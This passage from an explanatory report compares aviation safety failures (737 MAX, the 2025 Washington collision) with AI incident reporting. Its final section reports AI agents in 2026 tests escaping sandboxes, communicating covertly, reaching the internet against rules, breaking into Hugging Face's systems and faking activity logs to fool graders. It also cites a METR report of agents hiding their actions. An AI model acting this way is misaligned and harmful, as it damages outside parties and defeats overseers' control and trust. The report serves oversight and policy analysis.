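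On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat realised what was happening. The crew followed his instructions to cut the electric power to the stabiliser using two switches, and they landed safely. The captain entered several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches.

The same aircraft took off the next morning as Flight 610, with the same sensor, a new crew and no third pilot to help. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off.

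### The five months between the crashes

The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November. A binding order within nine days of the crash was an improvement on the DC-10 case, in which the FAA had settled for an informal agreement. But the directive left the software unchanged and reminded crews how to handle a stabiliser that moves by itself. It did not mention MCAS; FAA staff had named the system in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later, after many of them had asked for information. Most MAX pilots had never heard of it.

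On 3 December FAA staff estimated the risk that would remain if pilots followed the directive but Boeing did not change the software. They expected about 15 more fatal crashes, or one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a redesign, which the agency expected by July 2019.

A rough calculation suggests why officials may have thought they could wait. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the eight months until July would accumulate roughly 270 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash in that time would be about 3%.

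The estimate, however, assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. The committee thought this far too optimistic, given that a Boeing test pilot had failed in the simulator. The Lion Air flights don't support the assumption either. Of the two crews that had faced the malfunction, one crashed and the other needed a third pilot. If half of all crews responded wrongly, the same calculation would predict 1.4 crashes by July, though that figure is probably too high because neither Lion Air crew had seen the directive.

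Stephen Dickson, the FAA's administrator, told the committee in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it let the fleet keep flying. He later wrote that by the time the agency issued the directive, it had already decided MCAS needed a redesign. The FAA knew which system was at fault and relied on pilots to overcome it, unlike the British engineers who returned the Comet to service in 1954 without knowing why it had crashed. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the reliance on pilots by saying that they are part of the system. He also said he was not familiar with the details of the risk estimate.

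Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the crashes. On 10 March the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Flight 302 began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within about six minutes.

### Who grounded the MAX, and when

China was the first country to ground the MAX. By 12 March, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had also grounded it. The European Union as a whole and Canada also acted before the United States.

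The FAA told other countries on 11 March that it lacked the data to draw conclusions, and on the evening of 12 March it still saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. The next morning, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flights had followed similar paths. A part from the wreckage also showed that the wing flaps had been up, and MCAS operates only with the flaps up. The FAA grounded the fleet at 3 p.m. that day.

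The FAA wanted evidence connecting the two crashes before grounding the MAX, while other regulators grounded it without that evidence. The FAA's demand for proof was harder to defend because the agency already knew the aircraft had an uncorrected fault and had estimated in December that it would cause more crashes. No MAX crashed during the three-day delay, so the FAA's more serious mistake was deciding to wait for the redesign after making that estimate.

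### Different accounts of the cause

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in their final report on Flight 610. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they treated Boeing as the catalyst but thought the crash would not have happened without the other factors, which included the undetected sensor error and the incomplete log. AVweb's *Lion Air* adds gaps in training and poor coordination between the pilots. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance as issues*, the investigators said at a press conference that removing any one of the nine might have prevented the accident.

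The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also recorded the maintenance problems, but it put most of the blame on Boeing and the FAA. It pointed out that both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. The two accounts differ partly because the investigators had to explain one flight, while the committee was examining how the FAA had approved the aircraft.

The Ethiopian crash supports the committee's emphasis. The aircraft belonged to a different airline and had no known technical problems before its last flight. A complete entry in Lion Air's log might have saved Flight 610, but it would not have helped Flight 302. An MCAS that compared both sensors and could not keep pushing the nose down would have made both flights much safer, however well each airline maintained its aircraft.

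### The law of 2020 and the door panel of 2024

In a draft review in February 2019, FAA staff found no breach of the regulations in how Boeing had certified MCAS, and Boeing had reached the same conclusion. The committee argued that the rules needed to change if an aircraft this dangerous could comply with them.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but addressed several of the failures in the MAX's certification:

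- Manufacturers must give the FAA details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including the ways it can fail.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human reactions before it delegates findings on a critical design feature.
- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and companies may not interfere with their work.
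- Manufacturers must have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards.

The first two would have applied directly to MCAS and the ten-second simulator test. They depend on the manufacturer's honesty and on the FAA having people who can judge what it receives.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place, and that Boeing had no record of the work. The 2020 Act dealt mainly with the approval of designs, but this accident happened because the factory had not followed a sound design. The Act's most relevant provision, the requirement for a safety management system, had not prevented the mistake.

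The door panel case also suggests that taking work back from Boeing is not enough on its own. Each new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019, and FAA inspectors had issued them since then. An inspector at the end of the production line can't see bolts behind a finished cabin wall, so an accurate record of the repair, or a check while the panel was open, would have been better protection.

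### Boeing regains its authority

The FAA never withdrew all of Boeing's delegated powers. It took back the authority to issue certificates for the MAX and, in 2022, for the 787 because of production defects. FAA officials tried to return this authority in August 2023, according to View from the Wing, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on only three inspections. The door panel failure halted the attempt.

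The FAA's next attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that both had made comparable findings about production quality, and it let Boeing issue all certificates for the MAX and 787 from 20 July 2026. The agency renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years in May 2025. It also capped MAX production after the door panel failure, then raised the limit from 38 aircraft a month to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

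Alternating weeks between Boeing's inspectors and the government's is a fair test of whether Boeing's are more lenient, but it can't reveal defects that both groups overlook, such as the missing bolts. Because the inspections were of finished aircraft, they also provide little evidence about whether Boeing's representatives would now warn the FAA about a dangerous design.

The FAA says its inspectors will spend more time looking for problems earlier in production. That is a good argument for letting Boeing issue the certificates again, provided the inspectors do it.

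### Is delegation worth the risk?

Delegation alone cannot explain the MAX crashes. Four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, and American flying became much safer over the decades when the FAA relied on company staff. That record is evidence against the idea that delegation usually leads to disaster, though it doesn't show that delegation made flying safer. The committee examined only Boeing's programme, so it could not say whether other manufacturers' representatives were freer to speak.

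Boeing's record was poor even before the MAX. After battery fires on the 787 in 2013, the NTSB found that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. In 2015 the FAA settled a series of enforcement cases with Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if the company broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profits over roughly the period of the violations exceeded $80 billion, so the penalties gave it little financial reason to change.

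Some of the failures were inside the FAA and would have remained even if the agency had done all the certification work itself. Its managers overruled their own specialists on lightning protection for the 787 and sided with Boeing. Information about MCAS reached different FAA offices in fragments, so nobody there understood the whole system. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's aircraft certification service, 56% of respondents thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

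The stronger case is for keeping delegation but narrowing it. Boeing's engineers are better placed than the FAA's to calculate loads and run tests, and in 2015 and 2016 they asked the right questions about MCAS. But Boeing should not decide which of those questions the FAA hears about, because the answers can cost Boeing hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2020 Act moves in this direction, but the FAA still needs enough engineers of its own to understand and challenge what manufacturers disclose.

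## The 2025 Washington collision and the warnings already in the data

Boeing knew about dangers in the 737 MAX that it did not report to the FAA. In the next major accident in the United States, the FAA already had evidence of the danger in its own systems. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the country's deadliest air accident since November 2001.

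### The last two minutes

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Flight 5342, with 64 people on board, was arriving from Wichita after dark. The tower controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which would leave more room for departures. The helicopter was flying south along the river for a pilot's annual evaluation, with its crew using night vision goggles. It was following Route 4, a charted helicopter route along the east bank that crossed under the approach to runway 33.

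About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33, but the word "circling" did not come through on their radio. The jet was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aeroplanes approaching from the south. The instructor pilot said they had it in sight and asked for visual separation. The controller agreed, which made the helicopter crew responsible for watching the jet and staying clear of it. The crew had probably spotted a different aeroplane, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*.

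Twenty seconds before impact, with a conflict alarm sounding in the tower, the controller asked the helicopter's crew if they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which blocked the instruction. The instructor again reported the traffic in sight. The jet's crew could not hear these replies because helicopters used a separate frequency. The jet's collision avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic", but below 900 feet in a descent it does not tell pilots to climb or descend. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

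The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, although helicopters on that part of Route 4 were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how much error was allowed in a barometric altimeter, which calculates height from air pressure.

The controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, although the tower could have split the two jobs, and never warned the jet's crew. KTVZ reported that the NTSB thought the tower had enough staff, but a controller described feeling "overwhelmed". Supervisors had no structured way to judge when combining the jobs had become too risky.

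In December 2025 the government admitted in court that the helicopter's pilots and a controller had contributed to the crash, according to WTOP's *How the 2025 passenger jet, chopper crash near Reagan National has changed* (2025). The NTSB also included their errors among the causes, but the first cause it listed was the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach.

### A gap of 75 feet

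A jet on the normal approach to runway 33 passed about 75 feet above a helicopter flying at 200 feet over the east bank. The gap narrowed as the helicopter flew farther from the bank, and the chart did not limit that distance. Army performance standards allowed pilots to stray up to 100 feet from their intended height. A pilot aiming for 200 feet could therefore meet the standard and still climb into the path of a landing jet.

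The FAA had never designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed thought the route did keep them apart, and the chart was confusing because it called the same heights both "recommended" and "maximum". Only one of four pilots interviewed at PSA, the airline that operated Flight 5342, knew the routes and their heights in any detail. The approach charts that airline pilots used did not show the routes.

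Controllers sometimes held helicopters back until a jet had landed on runway 33, but no procedure required it. When they didn't, the pilots had to see each other. Investigators had described the limits of this method after the Grand Canyon collision of 1956. Over Washington at night, each crew had to find a light that barely seemed to move against the city lights.

### What the FAA's systems contained

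After the crash, ASIAS, the programme that pools airline safety data, counted 15,214 cases between October 2021 and December 2024 in which an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

The larger number works out to one event for every 62 airline operations. Many of these events were probably routine passes in which a pilot had the other aircraft in sight, and radar data can't distinguish those from near misses. The 85 closer events are stronger evidence of danger, and other sources also indicated a problem.

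| Source | Who could see it | What it contained on close encounters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Airlines, ASIAS | 85 reports involving helicopters, 2020–24 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA, ASIAS | 90 reports involving helicopters, 2013–24 |
| Automatic risk alerts from radar | FAA, ASIAS | 874 alerts of all kinds, 2022–25 |
| Radar tracks | FAA | 348 encounters within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4, 2018–25 |
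| NASA's confidential reports | Anyone | 33 reports involving helicopters, 1988–2024 |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | None |

In one NASA report from April 2024, an airline captain described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that the controller had not mentioned. The captain suggested timing approaches so that helicopters would not be underneath.

### Why nobody acted on it

The FAA had not set a number of close encounters that would trigger a change, and it had no standard definition of a close encounter. Its automatic system scored encounters by distance and closing speed and sent the riskiest to human reviewers, but the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They classified none of the 874 alerts as a near collision. A crew using visual separation has no fixed distance to keep, which may explain how reviewers could find a very close pass acceptable.

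In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for finding patterns across many encounters. It withdrew the process for revision after three months and had not introduced the new version nationwide by January 2026.

The airport looked safer than average by one common measure. Collision avoidance systems issued instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights there, compared with 21.7 nationally. But these systems do not issue such instructions near the ground, so the measure left out the part of the approach where the collision happened. They can issue a simpler traffic alert lower down, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record those alerts for later analysis. PSA required its pilots to report instructions to climb or descend, but not traffic alerts.

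The airline could not see the FAA's radar data on close encounters. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and did not analyse flight data from its own helicopters for safety. Defense Department policy required this analysis, but an Army official said the department had declined to pay for it. FAA radar data showed that about half of the flights on the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the height limit at some point.

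Most helicopter operators did not know they were setting off alarms in airliners. When one found out, it changed its procedures. That is only one example, but it suggests that sharing the data could have reduced the danger even if the FAA had not moved the route.

The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told senators in May 2026 that the problem was not a lack of data but "a failure to translate that data into action" (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*). That is a fair description of the FAA, which had access to nearly everything in the table, but it fits the airline and the Army less well because each saw only a small part of the data.

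As with the pilots' reports about LaGuardia, hindsight makes these warnings look clearer. But the FAA's own controllers had identified this location years earlier.

### The requests to move Route 4

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the airport. Controllers in the tower formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. Participants said they raised the idea again later, and one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no written record of the requests or of any reply.

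In 2022 the group made a smaller request, asking for the helicopter chart to mark three "hotspots" with a higher risk of collision, including one where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. The FAA's chart office refused because its specifications allowed hotspots only for ground movements. The collision happened inside one of the proposed hotspots.

FAA managers were supposed to review the helicopter chart every year, but the agency could not produce evidence that anyone had done so. The FAA also refused a regional supervisor's request in 2023 to reduce traffic at the airport, according to AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DCA followed years of ignored warnings* (2026). In May 2024, Congress added five daily round trips over the objections of the airport authority and local senators.

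According to The Spokesman-Review, FAA employees told investigators that managers discouraged some reports because they made the facility "look bad". But controllers did report the danger of Route 4 and proposed a specific remedy, so fear of reporting cannot be the main reason the FAA did not act. The controllers lacked the authority to move the route, and nobody with that authority had to give them a written answer.

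### What the FAA changed

The FAA restricted helicopters around the airport immediately after the crash. In March 2025 the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations, and within days the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. It also cut the hourly limit on arrivals from 36 to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*.

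The most far-reaching change came in March 2026, when the FAA suspended visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes around busy airports. Controllers must now use radar to keep them a set distance apart. Aeroplanes may still use visual separation from each other. Bedford said the FAA made the change after it analysed other airports and found that they also relied on visual separation where it was not enough.

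In its final report, the NTSB made 50 further recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In September 2026 the board called the FAA's answers to 11 of the 33 "unacceptable", as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*. One concerned equipment that the NTSB had been recommending for 18 years.

### The argument over traffic displays

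Since 2020, aircraft in the busiest US airspace have had to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and can show nearby traffic to pilots, but the FAA does not require it. In February 2008 the NTSB told the FAA that omitting ADS-B In from the planned rule would be a mistake. In 2012 Congress ordered the agency to start work on an ADS-B In requirement, then repealed the order in 2018, before the FAA had issued any such rule. In November 2024, less than three months before the collision, the FAA wrote that its existing requirements were adequate.

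The NTSB found in a simulation that such equipment would have given the jet's crew a spoken warning 59 seconds before impact, with the helicopter's direction, distance and relative height. The alert they actually received came about 20 seconds before impact and did not indicate where to look.

The helicopter crew already had tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before impact. But Army pilots rarely looked at the tablets while flying low, and their audio alerts did not play in the pilots' helmets. The NTSB therefore wants displays with alerts pilots can hear, and does not consider a tablet a substitute for a built-in display.

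The helicopter was not broadcasting its position. Investigators found the transponder switched on and traced the fault to wrong settings at installation, though news accounts often blame Army security policy. They concluded that the missing broadcasts had not contributed to the accident, since the jet had no equipment to receive them (ADS-B In) and controllers could see the helicopter on radar.

At the NTSB's hearing after the crash, an FAA official said the agency supported requiring ADS-B In. By September 2026, the FAA still had not told the board whether it would write such a rule, according to AVweb's *NTSB*. Congress had taken up two rival bills on the question.

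| Bill | Main provisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| ROTOR Act | ADS-B In for civil and military aircraft; tighter limits on military flights that do not broadcast | Passed the Senate unanimously in December 2025; failed in the House in February 2026 |
| ALERT Act | Measures that its sponsors say address all 50 recommendations | Passed the House 396–10 in April 2026 |

The House voted 264 to 133 for the ROTOR Act under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*), so the bill failed by one vote.

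The Pentagon had withdrawn its support the day before, citing "unresolved budgetary burdens" and risks to operational security, according to FOX 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*. The sponsors replied that the bill exempted certain classified flights. Sam Graves, who chairs the House Transportation Committee, objected to tying aviation to a single technology.

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy opposed the ALERT Act at that stage because it did not require ADS-B In (The Week, *House votes down Senate air safety legislation*, 2026). The version that passed in April did require it, but let private pilots use portable units (AVweb, *House Passes ALERT Act*, 2026). Portable units make the rule easier for small-aircraft owners to accept, but the Black Hawk's tablets show that a portable display can't warn pilots who neither see nor hear it.

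On 17 November 2026 Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a compromise that would require ADS-B In on airliners and other civil aircraft. Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk* that Cruz expected Congress to pass it by the end of the year. By early December, negotiators had not settled the rules for military aircraft, and no final bill had become law.

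The Army postponed its plan to resume helicopter training near the airport in December after lawmakers and the NTSB objected. It now hopes to start in January, but the FAA has not yet received a formal request (AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*).

### The National Academies review

Congress also asked the National Academies, which advises the government on science and engineering, to review safety at the airport. Its committee reported on 18 November 2026 and made 25 recommendations. AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* says the committee found that the FAA had not consistently used its data to spot new hazards or check whether its fixes had worked. The Army's risk assessment for the Black Hawk's last flight had not listed a collision with a civil aircraft as a specific hazard.

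The committee advised Congress to require a public study of the airport's safety and capacity before allowing more flights. It also wanted airlines to spread their flights more evenly through each hour, and the Army to ask whether routine training could take place elsewhere or in a simulator.

On equipment, it put less weight than the NTSB on fitting every aircraft with ADS-B In. It gave priority to traffic displays for aircraft without collision avoidance systems, and called for more capable avoidance systems on airliners and helicopters. In the NTSB's simulations of this accident's circumstances, a newer avoidance system that could give instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. The NTSB asked the FAA to study the lower limit before requiring it, because false alarms close to the ground could distract pilots.

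### Is American flying becoming less safe?

In November 2026 James Fallows, a journalist and private pilot, asked in *The New York Times Magazine* whether air travel was getting less safe. He accepted that it was "phenomenally safe" by every statistical measure but argued that the foundations of that record might be weakening. He cited the Washington collision, the LaGuardia crash of March 2026 and a cargo jet that ran off a runway in Miami in September. He also pointed to the dismissal of hundreds of FAA employees and cuts to federal advisory panels.

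The NTSB took the unusual step of publicly attacking Fallows's article, according to Daleo in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*. The agency said that aviation "remains incredibly safe" and that Fallows had distorted its remarks for political effect. It also objected to his statement that the Black Hawk crew had not monitored their traffic-avoidance systems. The NTSB's own report says the crew were probably not watching their tablets, but attributes this to the workload of flying low rather than negligence.

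Daleo compares the claims with accident figures for all US civil aviation, which fell from 6.6 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 to 4.5 in 2024. Private flying accounts for most of these accidents, so the figures are a poor measure of airline safety. The FAA's figures for runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission, are more relevant.

| Year | Incursions per million take-offs and landings | Most serious incursions |
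|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 28 | 16 |
| 2021 | 33 | 17 |
| 2022 | 32 | 18 |
| 2023 | 33 | 22 |
| 2024 | 30 | 7 |
| 2025 | 30 | 14 |
| 2026 (part) | 26 | 10 |

The overall rate has fallen since 2023. Serious incursions doubled in 2025 but stayed below the level of 2020–23, and the numbers are small enough that much of the change could be due to chance.

Death counts are an even weaker guide to recent trends. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University counted 73 deaths in US airline accidents from 2016 to 2025, according to GOOD's *Compared to driving, flying is extraordinarily safe*, and about nine in ten of them occurred in the Washington collision. Before that collision, US passenger airlines had gone almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash. If such crashes happen once every sixteen years on average, the chance of at least one in any two-year period is about 12%, so a single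 collision cannot show that the underlying risk has risen.

The figures therefore do not show that flying has become more dangerous. But they do not rule out Fallows's narrower argument, because the death rate looked excellent throughout the years when helicopters were passing under the approach to runway 33. Staff cuts could also take years to affect accident figures, and the FAA is now hiring. Bedford said the agency had placed over 2,000 trainee controllers in its academy in 2025 and would place another 2,200 in 2026.

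A consistent count of close encounters in the air would be better evidence for either side. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define these encounters and publish a database of them. In February 2026 Homendy told senators that the FAA had started to analyse its data but still had no simple definition of a close encounter, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year’s DCA*.

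## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the rules for reporting AI failures

Before the Washington collision, the FAA had records of thousands of close encounters but had never set a number of encounters that would force it to act. OpenAI had a similar problem in the summer of 2026. Its staff saw several signs that AI models were getting past the company's controls, but testing continued. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

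OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The models involved in the incident were working as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack, but it had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. Nobody was hurt, so in aviation the event would usually be classed as an incident rather than an accident. But Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, had to rebuild machines and replace stolen credentials.

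### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent but could not identify the agent's owner. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists.

Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. The company's technical report from late August shows that this is true but incomplete.

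| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken control of an internal service, and OpenAI shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
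| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | A third alert points to unusual activity linked to a test |
| 20 July | OpenAI compares evidence with Hugging Face and concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |

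The decision of 27 June is understandable, since people who run a hacking test expect to see hacking. The evidence of 5 July was much stronger, and OpenAI responded by closing the routes it had found. But OpenAI reports that the leaders of its incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. The tests resumed two days later, and by the next day agents had reached the internet another way. Similarly, engineers returned the Comet to service in 1954 after fixing the faults they could think of, before anyone understood the failure.

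OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The events of May and June were near misses in the aviation sense. They exposed the same weakness as the break-in did, but at a time when no outside company had suffered serious damage.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which models under test had entered the systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April. It sent notices to the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the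 intrusions.

Those incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A larger search of roughly 481 million transcripts found a fourth case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic did not discover that case, which dated from January, until August.

An airline knows when one of its aircraft has crashed, but Anthropic went seven months without knowing that one of its models had entered someone else's systems. If a law counts its reporting deadline from the day of discovery, how soon an incident is reported therefore depends on how hard the developer looks for it.

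### What California requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require frontier developers to report serious failures. Its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
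- A catastrophic risk leads to harm. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
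- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The developer must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

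At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The first three categories plainly did not apply, because nobody was hurt and no estimate put the damage near $1 billion, but it is less clear whether the fourth did.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap to the law's express exclusion of the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Some of the early warnings also came from training runs, which the exclusion does not mention.

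A better argument for the state's position is that the break-in may not have involved the kind of deception the law covers. Outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI says the agents were mostly trying to fool the software that graded the test. It reports that it found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers, and that the tampering it observed did not alter the logs its monitors used. Both accounts appeared in late August, so Snow spoke before the most relevant evidence was public. Even if the agents did deceive OpenAI, the state would still have to decide whether this demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the law gives no method for judging that.

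The high threshold was deliberate. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments in 2025 narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that result in harm. Aviation law sets a much lower threshold. An airline must tell the NTSB immediately if an aircraft's flight controls fail, even if the aircraft lands safely. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model does not have to report it unless the loss of control injures someone or meets another definition of a critical safety incident.

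A high threshold can make sense in a new reporting system, because software companies face minor intrusions all the time and a small office could not study them all. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The law could still require a report when a model attacks another company on its own, which is much rarer than an ordinary intrusion, without covering every minor incident.

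### What happens to a report in California

Developers and members of the public can file reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The state's public records law does not apply to reports from developers. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

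The California Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That summary need not mention the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI failure of the year. NASA, by contrast, can issue an alert about an aviation hazard as soon as its analysts recognise one, and anyone can search its database of anonymous reports.

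Even if nothing has gone wrong, large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office a summary about every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. In principle, the state could have learned of OpenAI's trouble in May and June from such a summary. But the developer writes the assessment, so the state learns only about dangers the developer has recognised.

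The attorney general can go to court to seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

### New York and the European Union

California's law has influenced others. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) mentions New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of 2025 and an Illinois law of 2026, the first in the country to require outside safety auditors. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline helps only when the event meets its definition of a safety incident. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it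 was not in force in July 2026.

The European Union has two sets of rules for reporting AI incidents, which news coverage often confuses. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The provider must report any serious incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days, but within ten days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for some products until August 2028. Article 73 does not fit the July incident well in any case, because an experimental model in a laboratory is not a high-risk product on the market.

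Since August 2025, a separate article has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets more precise deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

Unlike SB 53, the code therefore names the kind of event that happened in July. It is less clear whether the duty covers the model mainly responsible, an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell in Europe or anywhere else. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which laws, if any, had required it.

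### Databases of AI incidents

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with public databases. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and is modeled partly on aviation's records, collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. Both rely mainly on news reports.

That makes them useful for studying failures that people can see, such as a chatbot's bad advice, but a poor source for events inside a developer's own test environment. Before 16 July, no journalist could have known about the events at OpenAI in May and June, and without Anthropic's review, people might never have learned of its four cases.

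Some developers will share more with a researcher they trust. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a report based on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped from test environments, and some had tried to hide what they had done.

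As in Washington, there was evidence of the danger before the damage occurred. But the FAA had the power to move a helicopter route, whereas METR could only publish its findings and hope that the companies would act.

### Who investigated

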